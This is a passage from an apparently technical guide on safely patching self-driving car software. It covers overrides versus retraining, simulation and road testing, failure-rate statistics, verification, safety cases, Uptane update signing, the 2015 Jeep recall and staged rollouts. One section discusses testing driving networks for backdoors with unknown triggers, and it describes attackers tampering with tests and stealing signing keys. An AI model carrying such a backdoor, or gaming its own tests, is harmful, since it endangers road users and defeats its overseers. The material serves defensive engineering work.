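In the earlier example, retraining fixed 120 scenarios and broke 70. Suppose a rule fixes only 60 but breaks 10. Failures again fall from 200 to 150, but the negative flip rate is 0.1% instead of 0.7%. The 10 new failures are also much easier to find. If the rule activates in only 300 of the 10,000 scenarios, engineers can review all 300 by hand. A retrained model could behave differently in any of the 10,000, and in situations that no scenario covers.

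An override is the better first repair when engineers can describe the dangerous situation and detect it independently. It is a poor choice for a fault that appears in many forms, because each form needs another condition and each condition adds conflicts. Retraining can teach the model to handle variations nobody listed, and after tampering it is the only one of the five methods that removes the bad data's influence at its source.

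A maker will often want both, keeping the override in place while it retrains the model. But if the override stays on during testing, the new model can pass without having learned to stop, because the override stops the car each time. Engineers should first test the new model in simulation with the override off, then test the two together if they plan to keep the override. They also need to mark recordings in which the override took control, or the next model may learn from actions that the current model never chose.

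## Testing the patch before release

A patch has to remove the fault without causing a worse one. Engineers usually begin with tests that take minutes and put nobody at risk, and move to real cars only after the patch passes. They should test the exact file they plan to release and record its hash with every result, because compressing a model for the car's computer can change how the car drives.

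### From replay to a closed course

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the original failures | Whether the new model still makes the wrong choice at the recorded moment | What would have happened next; other forms of the same fault |
| Regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios rerun for every release | Situations that the old version handled and the new one does not | Situations that nobody put in the suite |
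| Closed-loop simulation | How the car's choices play out, including in crashes too dangerous to stage | Faults that depend on details the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware bench | Slow responses, overheating, memory errors | How the car moves on a real road |
| Closed course | Braking, steering and sensing on a real car | Rare events; ordinary road users |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements with the current driver in real traffic | The consequences of the new model's choices |
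| Supervised road driving | How the whole car behaves among real people | Faults too rare for a small test fleet |

Replaying a recording is an open-loop test, meaning the model's output does not affect its next input. If the new model brakes where the recorded car drove past a stopped school bus, the recording can't show whether the car would have stayed stopped.

In a closed-loop simulation, the model's decisions move the simulated car and change what it sees. Small steering errors can then build up until the car leaves its lane, which open-loop tests miss, according to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulations in which a car met a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Two research models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of the runs despite strong open-loop results.

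Simulated traffic is another source of error. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares two ways to control the other cars. They can repeat their recorded movements, which are realistic but don't respond to the car under test, or an algorithm can steer them, which lets them respond but may make their behaviour unrealistic. If a patched car now stops for the bus, the car behind may follow its recorded path and hit the patched car. Engineers have to recognise that as a fault in the simulation, or they may reject a good patch.

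A full regression suite can take a long time to run. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes ways to order the tests so that engineers find bad patches sooner, such as starting with tests that are varied and quick to run, or with those most likely to end in a collision. A patch that passes the early tests still has to pass the rest, and engineers should count its negative flips (tests that the old software passed and the patched software fails) as well as its total score.

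Engineers can measure how quickly the new model responds by connecting the car's actual computer to recorded or simulated sensor signals on a hardware bench. If the model takes a tenth of a second longer to respond, a car at 25 mph travels almost four feet farther before it starts to brake. Engineers should also run the computer through each low-power mode on the bench, since Tesla's false-braking fault of 2021 appeared only after the car had been asleep.

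Closed-course tests add real brakes, tyres and sensors. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests with a Ford E-Transit van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled board. A crew can repeat such a scene only a limited number of times a day, so these tests are better for checking whether the simulator predicts the car's braking correctly than for measuring rare failures.

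### Shadow mode and supervised driving

In shadow mode, the new model runs on a car in real traffic and receives live sensor data while the current model or a human controls the car. The car saves a recording whenever the new model's plan differs substantially from what the driver did, and engineers review the differences. The method puts nobody at extra risk and can cover far more miles than a test fleet. It is especially good at finding unnecessary actions, such as stopping for a yellow lorry because of a new school-bus rule.

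A difference between the new plan and what the car actually did isn't necessarily a mistake, and shadow mode can't show where the new plan would have led. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome for each event, and it had to use a simulator to replay the same scene with a different action. Engineers reviewing a shadow-mode disagreement also have to replay the scene in a simulator.

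When testers score a model's plans without letting it drive, a low score doesn't prove that the model drives badly, because a car makes a new plan several times a second and may never drive the later part of an old one. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* compared two versions of one model in simulation, one trained further in open loop and the other in closed loop. Scored this way, 76.5% of the open-loop version's plans were free of collisions, compared with 53.4% for the closed-loop version. The researchers explain that closed-loop training had concentrated on one point of the planned path, whereas the score covered the whole path.

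Shadow mode is of little use where the maker has already restricted its fleet. If the cars stay off flooded roads, the new model gets no data from them unless a human drives there. The car's computer may also be too weak to run both models at once, in which case engineers have to save the sensor data and run the new model on it later.

In supervised road driving, the new model controls the car while a trained driver watches and takes over when necessary. A fleet of 50 test cars, each driving eight hours a day at an average of 25 mph, covers 10,000 miles a day, so a fault that occurs once per million miles has only about a 1% chance of appearing on any given day. When the driver takes over, engineers need a simulator to work out whether the car would have crashed.

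### When the simulator has changed

A better score in simulation is evidence that the patch works only if the old software was scored in the same version of the simulator. Some simulators are neural networks that their makers retrain, and Waymo's shares a base model with its driving software.

A change in the test software can escape notice if it barely moves overall accuracy. Huo and colleagues found that their software for testing V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, had averaged empty entries into the scores. Correcting this moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests. Eight of these switched between correct under all four settings and wrong under all four.

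The scoring change described earlier altered 214 results. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points even though the model got two fewer tests right by majority vote, because more tests ended in a tie between the four settings and the accuracy figure left ties out. In 43 tests, the model did worse but the majority verdict stayed the same, so comparing only the verdicts would have missed them. A rule that accuracy must not fall would have accepted both changes. The experiment covered only two changes to one model's test software and did not involve a driving simulator, but a maker that approves patches by total score could make the same mistake.

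The maker should run the old driving model again in the current simulator before comparing the patch's score with the old release's. Suppose the old release passed 9,800 of 10,000 scenarios in March and the patch passes 9,850 in June. If the old release also passes 9,850 in June, the simulator has become easier and the patch has gained nothing overall. The maker should therefore give the simulator and the scoring software version numbers and hashes, as it does for the driving model.

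### How many clean tests are enough

If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of encounters, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent encounters without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 encounters with school buses at that confidence level, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If they stopped at 1,000, such a fault would have a 37% chance of going undetected. If the car fails once during the test, they need about 4,700 encounters in total to support the same claim.

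The encounters must be independent and representative of those on the road. Three thousand variations of one recording, all with the same bus on the same sunny street, are weak evidence of how the patch handles buses in the rain. Real encounters are more varied but slow to collect. If a car meets a stopped school bus once per 1,000 miles, 3,000 encounters take three million miles, or 300 days of driving for the 50 test cars.

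The same formula gives a much larger number for deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $p$ is 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the cars would have to drive

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx \frac{2.996}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

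without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, it would take about 137 weeks, or more than two and a half years. One death in that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting a limit on it, would take 8.8 billion.

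Injuries are easier to measure than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet covered that distance in two weeks, but no large fleet is likely to go that far without an injury.

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Philip Koopman called the paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither its questions nor its calculations were dated, and that Bayesian methods would give similar results. The calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it don't change, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in the same discussion. This assumption is the main difficulty for a patch, which changes the system,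 so strictly the count starts again at zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires reliability tests to use the same software version, and says that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for learned components.

### Arguing that little else changed

A maker cannot wait 137 weeks to release an emergency patch, so it has to test the changed behaviour thoroughly and argue that the rest of the car's driving is as safe as before.

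This argument can work well for a small addition to the code. The new version can fail where the old one would have succeeded only if the two behave differently. The number of new failures per mile is therefore

$$d \times q,$$

where $d$ is how often per mile the behaviour differs and $q$ is the chance that a difference leads to a new failure. Suppose the fleet's logs show that a new school-bus rule would change the car's behaviour once per 100,000 miles, and 3,000 clean tests show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. The rule then adds at most about one failure per 100 million miles. To show the same thing by driving alone, the fleet would need about 300 million clean miles.

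The argument is weak for a retrained network because new weights change the output slightly at almost every moment, so $d$ is no longer small. Engineers can ignore differences below a certain size, but small differences sometimes matter. A car that edges a few inches further into a junction may cause another driver to brake or swerve, and the old and new software are then in different situations.

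Limiting how much the weights change doesn't solve this. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes proofs that a model differs from a trusted one only within set limits, such as a cap on the total size of the change. An auditor can check such a proof without seeing the weights. These proofs would help show that nobody had made an unapproved change, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, as it did in the toy school-bus model.

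The old version's safe miles provide some evidence that the patched version is safe, though perhaps not much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how far safe driving in winter supports a claim about summer. They assumed that the software stayed the same and that the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario added less. Their analysis leaves software updates to future work. Related methods cover changed software, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), but they rely on assumptions that the change was an improvement, which is uncertain for a hurried patch.

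### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A common method, bound propagation, starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If every value in that range is safe, the proof is complete. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the network is unsafe.

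Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A network is locally robust around an image if changing the image by less than a set amount never alters its answer. A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a stop sign covers a vast number of slightly altered copies, but not a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

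*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verification tools. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, in 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights and other parameters, featured in only 18 problems, some of which let just a single pixel vary. Two image classifiers built as transformers, a design common in recent driving models, had at most 76,000 parameters because the researchers who supplied them had shrunk them to make proofs feasible. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, so a maker should check important proofs with a second tool.

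In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied verification to steering. They trained four small networks, of 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car at 20 mph on a highway and an urban main road. At many points along the road, they blended a clear image with one showing fog, night or low sun. They then calculated how far the steering could drift at any strength of the blend, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

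On the urban road, a network trained only in clear conditions would have passed a check that used only full-strength images of fog and low sun. Full fog shifted its average steering by 0.69 times the allowed amount, and full low sun by 0.37 times. The largest shifts came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the allowed amount at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. In simulated drives, the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

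Another network, trained in all the conditions, stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed verification, because its steering could exceed the limit if the strength of the condition varied from point to point in the worst possible way. No simulated drive included such a pattern. The proofs also cover only the drift from the network's own steering in clear conditions, so they would not reveal that it steers badly on a clear day. A blended image also may not look like real light fog.

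A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after every patch. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a way to reuse parts of an old proof after compressing a network. The method works better for quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, than for pruning, which removes parts of the network.

Nobody has published a proof that a full-size commercial driving model drives safely. A 2026 review, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, finds that formal verification of end-to-end models is much less developed than ordinary benchmarking. For an emergency patch, verification is most useful on a small part of the system, such as the logic of an override or a small network that detects a school bus's stop arm.

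### Revising the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an update, the maker has to decide which parts of the argument still hold. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) studied how to organise a safety case for Wayve, a British company whose system uses a single network for the whole driving task. One of the researchers works at Wayve.

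Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a safety case in which the maker must also record possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. One application of the method splits the argument by stage of development, then by people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and a complete case has at least 150 parts. When the system changes, the maker assesses the impact, runs regression tests, verifies and validates the system again, records the new configuration, updates the safety case and informs the people affected.

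The study doesn't work through an actual update, but for a school-bus patch the review of the evidence might look like this:

| Existing evidence | After adding a stopping rule | After retraining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the brakes themselves | Keep | Keep |
| Simulations of ordinary driving | Repeat those in which the rule activates | Repeat all |
| Records of the training data | Keep | Replace |
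| Proofs about the network | Keep | Run again |
| Miles driven by the old version | Keep, with an argument that little else changed | Treat as weak support |

The maker would also add new defeaters, such as that the simulator has changed since the last release or that all the recorded buses come from one city. To do this within hours, it needs to know in advance which evidence depends on which file. Chen and colleagues track these dependencies in spreadsheets and plan to automate the diagrams.

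A revised safety case can be complete and still support a bad patch. In the Wayve study, the evidence for change management consists of documents describing the maker's methods and audit reports on those documents. An audit can confirm that the maker has a sound procedure for regression tests without showing that a given patch passed enough of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence. The safety case also needs to include the test results for the release itself, with sample sizes and failures.

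### Testing against an attacker

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble what the car will meet on the road, but an attacker can choose what the car meets. Passing 10,000 scenarios puts no upper bound on how often a backdoor works if none of them contains its trigger. More miles in shadow mode or with a supervising driver don't help if the attacker keeps the trigger off the road until the maker lifts its restrictions.

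If investigators know the trigger, engineers can insert it into thousands of varied scenes and run each scene with and without it. Three thousand runs with the trigger and no failures would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate for that trigger. They would provide no evidence about a second backdoor with a different trigger.

When the trigger is unknown, engineers can search for it, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that no trigger remains. Inputs that make a network fail can be hidden from standard search methods, as they deliberately were in SoundnessBench, a set of problems used in a neural network verification competition. A formal proof could in principle rule out every possible sticker of a given size at a given place in an image as a trigger, even if engineers did not know which one the attacker had chosen. This is currently feasible only for networks much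 simpler than a full driving model, and the proof would not cover a trigger such as two cars overtaking at once.

If the patch fixes a natural weakness, testers who know how it works should try to get around it, as a real attacker would. If the attacker got in through the car's software, engineers should repeat the original break-in on a patched car, because a driving test can't show that the way in is closed. They should also run the regression suite from an offline copy made before the attack, since an intruder who reached the training servers could have altered the tests or the criteria for passing them.

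If the tampering has an unknown trigger, the maker has to justify release mainly with the new model's training record. A maker without a trustworthy record should keep its restrictions in place, however well the patched cars drive.

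## Delivering the patch securely

An attacker who controls the channel that delivers the patch can install software on every car in the fleet. Before sending the patch, the maker therefore has to find out whether anyone has broken into the channel.

Break-ins at update servers are common in ordinary computing. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the update framework of that name, lists 17 organisations and projects whose software repositories attackers had compromised, including Microsoft, Adobe and Debian. In one case, a compromised download server gave out an altered database tool that let attackers run their own code on any machine that installed it.

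Carmakers protect updates with digital signatures. The maker signs each update with a private key that it keeps secret, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the update or signs it with a different key, the check fails.

This works only while the private key stays secret. Cars differ in their hardware and installed versions, so makers want a server to choose and sign the right software for each car automatically. The server must then store the key, and an attacker who breaks in can use it, as Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018) explain in a later article, also called *Uptane*.

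### How a car checks an update

Uptane solves this with two servers, called repositories. The image repository holds every software file the maker has approved, with a signed list of the files' names, sizes and hashes. People manage it and sign new files with offline keys, which the server cannot reach. The director repository decides which files each car should install. It works automatically, so its everyday keys have to be online. A car installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

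Delivering a new driving model takes six steps:

1. The car's main update computer, the Primary, sends the director a signed report of the software on each of the car's computers.
2. The director compares the report with its database, works out which files fit together on this car, and signs a list of what each computer should install.
3. The Primary checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates on the director's list.
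4. It checks the image repository's list in the same way and confirms that the two lists agree about the file.
5. It downloads the file, checks its hash and passes it to the computer that will run it.
6. That computer makes its own checks, installs the file and signs a report of what it now has.

Under Uptane, the Primary must do full verification, which consists of the checks in steps 3 and 4. Small control computers may instead do partial verification, which checks only a single list from the director. The computer that runs the driving model should have enough processing power for full verification.

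Each repository divides its signing among four roles with separate keys. The numbers below are examples from Uptane's deployment advice. "5 of 8" means that eight people hold keys and a car needs signatures from any five.

| Role | What it signs | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that cars should trust for every role | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
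| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of files | 3 of 4, offline | One key, online |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | 1 of 2, online or offline | One key, online |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | 1 of 2, online or offline | One key, online |

If an attacker sends a car a malicious driving model, the car rejects it because neither repository has signed its hash. The car also rejects a replayed older model if the model's release counter is too low, as in the earlier rollback example.

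In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the car a genuine but outdated list, so the car never detects that a patch exists. Expiry dates limit how long this can work, because the car rejects an expired list. The director's list might expire after a day. The car needs a trustworthy clock to check the date, and Uptane advises against getting the time from GPS because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

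An attacker can also try to combine genuine files that don't work together, such as a new driving model and old camera firmware. The snapshot stops anyone without the keys from mixing lists of different ages. The cars' signed reports help the maker notice if only some of a car's computers installed their part of an update.

Uptane can't deliver a message over a blocked network. A car that receives nothing will detect that its list has expired, but it still won't have the patch.

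### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still protects the car |
|---|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Delay or block updates | The car rejects altered files and expired lists |
| The director's online keys | Withhold a patch, or assign approved files that don't work together | Full verification rejects unapproved files |
| The image repository and one supplier's keys | Publish malicious files for that supplier's computers | Cars don't install them unless the director assigns them |
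| Both of the above | Install malicious software on that supplier's computers | The supplier's keys don't work for other suppliers' files |
| The director's online keys and enough of the image repository's keys | Install anything on every car | Nothing, until the maker replaces the keys |

The second row has an exception. A computer that does only partial verification would accept malicious software signed with the director's key if the attacker could also send messages on the car's internal network.

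Requiring several keys makes theft much harder. If each of eight keys had an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least five would be about

$$\binom{8}{5}(0.01)^5(0.99)^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{-9},$$

or 1 in 180 million, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. Real thefts aren't independent. Eight keys in the same safe are little better than one, so the holders should keep them in different places and preferably on different types of device.

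### Why a signed model can still be dangerous

A signature proves who released a model, not that the model is safe. An attacker who gets the maker to sign a tampered model doesn't need to steal any keys, because the model will pass the car's signature check. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 was genuine, so checking its signature would not have kept it off the road.

Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the systems that build the software. It recommends combining its checks with tools such as in-toto, which has the person or program that carries out each step of building a file sign a record of it. A car or server can then reject the file if an unauthorised person or program performed one of the steps.

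Before signing, the people who hold the offline keys should also compute the model's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the hash in the test results. If the hashes differ, the file is not the one the engineers tested. The key holders should get the results directly from those engineers, because an intruder on the build server could have changed both the model and the results stored there.

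### Recovering from a key theft

If an attacker has copied the director's online keys, shutting down the server won't stop them from using the keys elsewhere. The maker has to rebuild the server before replacing the keys, or the attacker may steal the new ones too. Five of the eight root key holders then sign a new root file that revokes the stolen keys and lists their replacements.

A car accepts the new root file only if enough keys from the old root file and enough from the new one have signed it. It must also install every root file in order. A car that has spent a year in a garage can therefore update from its old keys to the current ones, one root file at a time.

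If the attacker signed a list with a very high number, such as one million, cars that received it would also reject the maker's genuine lists, which have lower numbers, as out of date. Uptane deals with this by having cars delete their old timestamp and snapshot files when the keys for those roles change.

If the attacker also reached the image repository, the maker restores its files from an offline backup and replaces the affected keys there. Cars normally check for new image repository keys only when they have something to install, so the maker may need to send a dummy update that changes only a version number.

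If attackers steal the director's keys, Uptane recommends that the maker consider bringing in every vehicle, usually to a dealer, for a safety inspection and new keys. Computers that do only partial verification can't securely replace their keys over the air. If a supplier loses its keys, only cars with that supplier's software need a visit. If the keys that identify individual car computers leak, the maker should replace them by hand, because it can't tell remotely whether it is talking to the car or to the attacker.

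A maker with a large fleet has to decide which cars to bring in first. Suppose it has 100,000 cars, and 30,000 are an older model whose brake computer does only partial verification. All 30,000 need a visit, because the attacker may have replaced the brake software. Of the 70,000 newer cars, 69,500 pass attestation from protected hardware, and the 500 that fail or don't respond also need a visit. At 1,000 cars a day, inspecting these 30,500 would take about a month. The maker could send new keys to the other 69,500 over the air and inspect them later, though this is less cautious than inspecting every car at once. If the older cars had full verification on every computer, the first round of inspections might take a day or two.

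### Keeping the updater and the brakes separate

Uptane assumes that an attacker may control the Primary or another computer in a car, but not both. A maker that runs the updater on the driving computer breaks this assumption. An attacker who takes over that computer can refuse the patch but report it as installed. Even without an attack, if the driving model makes its computer crash repeatedly, the updater crashes too, and the maker can no longer repair the car remotely.

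The updater should run on a separate computer from the one that drives the car, with its own storage and network connection. It should be able to restart the driving computer and replace its software even when that computer doesn't respond. It also needs to check independently whether the car is parked, for example by reading the parking brake and wheel sensors directly. Otherwise a compromised driving computer could report that a moving car is parked and trigger an installation on the road.

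An attacker who controls the driving computer can discard any stop order that has to pass through it. A separate controller should therefore be able to receive the order and apply the brakes, using sensors that the driving computer can't switch off. It should also slow the car if the driving computer stops sending regular signals that it is working.

A separate safety checker could make some patches smaller. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a checker that judges each plan before a system carries it out. Engineers could fix the checker with small signed updates, without retraining the system that makes the plans. The paper demonstrates this with a learned model of unsafe areas and a simulated medical assistant, but not on vehicles. However, anyone who can update the checker can make it approve dangerous plans, so its updates need the same protection as the driving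 model's.

### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek revealed that they had remotely taken control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee on a St. Louis freeway. They got in through its Uconnect entertainment system, which accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network without checking who was connecting. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, explains that the system had direct access to the vehicle's controls, so an intruder could send commands to the brakes and steering. The Jeep was not self-driving, but a self-driving fleet would have the same problem if its entertainment systems had that access.

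The maker, Fiat Chrysler, had known about the weakness for 18 months. According to the chronology its American company gave NHTSA (FCA US, 2015), an outside security test found the open connection in January 2014. The supplier began work on a fix at once, and new cars started to receive improvements that July. Owners of existing cars had to wait until 16 July 2015, when the company released an update that they could download or have a dealer install. Dark Reading's *Car Hacking Shifts Into High Gear* reports that the notice described the update as an improvement to the radio. Owners whose radios worked therefore had little reason to install it.

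Sprint acted much faster. It tested a block on the vulnerable connection in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day. Owners didn't have to do anything, and no services were interrupted. The block closed the long-range route into the cars but left their software unchanged. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), an attack was then possible only from within about 30 metres, and only on the cars of the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the wireless hotspot. However, Automotive Fleet reported that NHTSA had warned that the block might not cover every vehicle and did not address other ways in.

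A driverless fleet could use a similar block, but it would have to be just as narrow. Cutting off the cars' whole mobile connection would also cut off the remote staff who help them when they get stuck.

NHTSA asked for a recall on 21 July, and Fiat Chrysler agreed two days later, while denying that the weakness was legally a defect. The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles. The company knew of no attacks outside research. It later had to recall Jeep Renegades too, which the first recall had left out.

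Fiat Chrysler sent the fix to owners on USB sticks. The first letters went out on 25 August, more than a month after the recall decision. FCA US's *Dealer Service Instructions for Safety Recall R40* (2015) list four versions of the update, and using a stick in the wrong vehicle could permanently damage its radio. The engine had to run for up to 25 minutes, outdoors or with good ventilation. In September the company added instructions for recovering from a failed update. Sending sticks by post also taught owners to trust sticks that came in the post, which an attacker could also send. In its advisory on the same flaw, ICS-CERT told owners not to insert media of unknown origin into their cars.

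NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how slowly the repairs progressed:

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Almost a year after the Jeep recall, about 280,000 vehicles still lacked the fix. By comparison, Tesla's over-the-air recall of December 2023 reached about 90% of a larger fleet within five months. The Jeep figures also include vehicles that dealers inspected and found not to need the update. Some repairs were made over the air, without a USB stick or a dealer. In another letter, *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US told owners of some 2014 Grand Cherokees that it had already updated their radios this way. That may explain part of the jump in late 2016.

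### Weaknesses found in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the security company Kaspersky exploited weaknesses involving a carmaker's contractors to gain full control of the system the carmaker uses to communicate with its vehicles (ohsem.me, 2025). The researchers found a command that let them upload modified firmware. A car that requires firmware to be signed with offline keys should reject such a file, even if it comes from the carmaker's own server.

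Other weaknesses involved remote commands, which Uptane doesn't cover. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026) reports that an outsider could use a Subaru staff website to unlock a customer's car and start its engine. EVMagz describes a flaw in another carmaker's dealer website, used by more than 1,000 US dealerships, that gave a researcher nationwide administrator access and the ability to unlock cars. If a driverless fleet accepts stop orders or new restrictions through a website like these, someone with a stolen login could disrupt the fleet without touching the update system. Cars should check a signature on each order, and fleet-wide orders should need two people's approval, like the off switch described earlier.

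Attackers can also get in through equipment that the carmaker didn't install. In 2026 researchers at UC San Diego described a flaw in a dealer-installed alarm that let anyone within Bluetooth range unlock the car. At least 2.2 million cars have the alarm. An attacker could also disable the ignition and strand the driver, according to Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device*. The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and the alarm company released a fix on 20 July 2026. The company considers the real-world risk low.

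The updater can also contain the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Kenwood DNR1007XR startUpdateProcess Command Injection Vulnerability* (2026) describes an entertainment unit whose update routine did not check text before using it in a system command, which let someone inside the car run any command with full privileges. Kenwood has fixed the flaw, but a carmaker with a similar one would have to deliver the repair through the faulty updater or bring the cars in.

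## Rolling the patch out in stages

A patch can pass every test, arrive with a valid signature and still cause harm on the road. A staged rollout limits that harm. The maker installs the patch on a small group of cars, watches them, and then decides whether to continue with a larger group. The other cars remain compromised while they wait, so a slower rollout leaves them at risk for longer.

### Choosing the first cars

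The first group should cover every kind of car in the fleet and every kind of place where it drives. Suppose a fleet has four generations of hardware and drives in three climates and on four types of road. That makes 48 combinations, and 20 cars from each would make a group of 960. A random sample of the same size could easily miss some combinations. One that makes up 0.1% of the fleet would have about a 38% chance of being left out.

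Model year doesn't reliably indicate which parts a car contains. In April 2025 Volvo released software version 3.5.14, which it gave dealers as the remedy for a recall of 413,151 US cars with faulty rear-view cameras. The same version introduced a brake fault in some plug-in hybrids and electric cars. If the driver coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in a mode that slows the car without the brake pedal, the car could lose all braking when the driver then pressed the pedal, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). The brake recall covered 11,469 US cars, less than 3% of the number in the camera recall. Volvo told dealers that some were cars from 2020 to 2024 that had received a replacement brake module. A trial group picked by model year could have left those cars out, and a trial in a flat region could have missed the fault.

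Some combinations of parts and software are too rare to appear in any trial. In August 2025 Ford recalled eight Mustang Mach-E cars because an over-the-air brake update could disable their power brake assist, stability control and driver assistance. Dealers had repaired these cars incorrectly in an earlier recall, according to NHTSA (2025). Transport Canada (2025) says Ford may also have sent some cars the wrong update for their brake computer. Each car should therefore check its actual parts and software against the patch's requirements, and not install the patch if they don't match.

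### Widening the release

A plan for a fleet of 2 million privately owned cars might look like this:

| Stage | Cars | What it can reveal | What the maker needs before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cars | 50 | Failed installations and obvious faults | Every car starts, drives and can return to the old version |
| Mixed sample | 1,000 | Faults tied to one type of hardware or climate | Results from all 48 combinations |
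| One region | 10,000 | Overloaded servers or support staff; trouble when patched cars meet | Normal waiting times for support |
| Wide sample | 100,000 | Rare harms | Enough time for late reports to arrive |
| Everyone else | About 1.9 million | Very rare harms | No end to monitoring |

Volvo also used stages when it had to replace the camera remedy. Cars that already had the old remedy needed the new one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025). Under the schedule in Volvo's dealer notice, *Recall R10333* (2025), workshops got the software in February 2026. The over-the-air release began with 2025 cars on 9 March, continued with 2023 and 2024 cars on 16 and 23 March, and reached 2021 and 2022 cars from 30 March. Staggering the dates limits how many cars a bad update can reach in a week. But good results on 2025 cars are weak evidence about 2021 cars, which may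 have different hardware. Volvo could have kept the same dates and included a few cars of every year in the first week.

The maker should write its stopping rules before the first installation, because engineers who have worked on a patch for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Each rule needs an event to count, a limit and a comparison group. For example, the maker might halt the rollout if patched cars brake hard significantly more often than similar unpatched cars on the same days. Choosing at random which cars get the patch first makes the comparison fair, since a storm or a holiday then affects both groups alike.

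A car that stops reporting after an installation should count as a failure until someone finds out why, because otherwise the worst faults would look like missing data.

When the results cross a limit, the update server should automatically stop offering the patch and cancel it on cars that have downloaded but not installed it. Stopping the rollout doesn't help cars that already have the patch, so the maker also needs a rollback or a restriction ready for them. An attacker might fake fault reports to keep the patch from spreading, so engineers should be able to resume the rollout once they have checked the reports and two people have approved.

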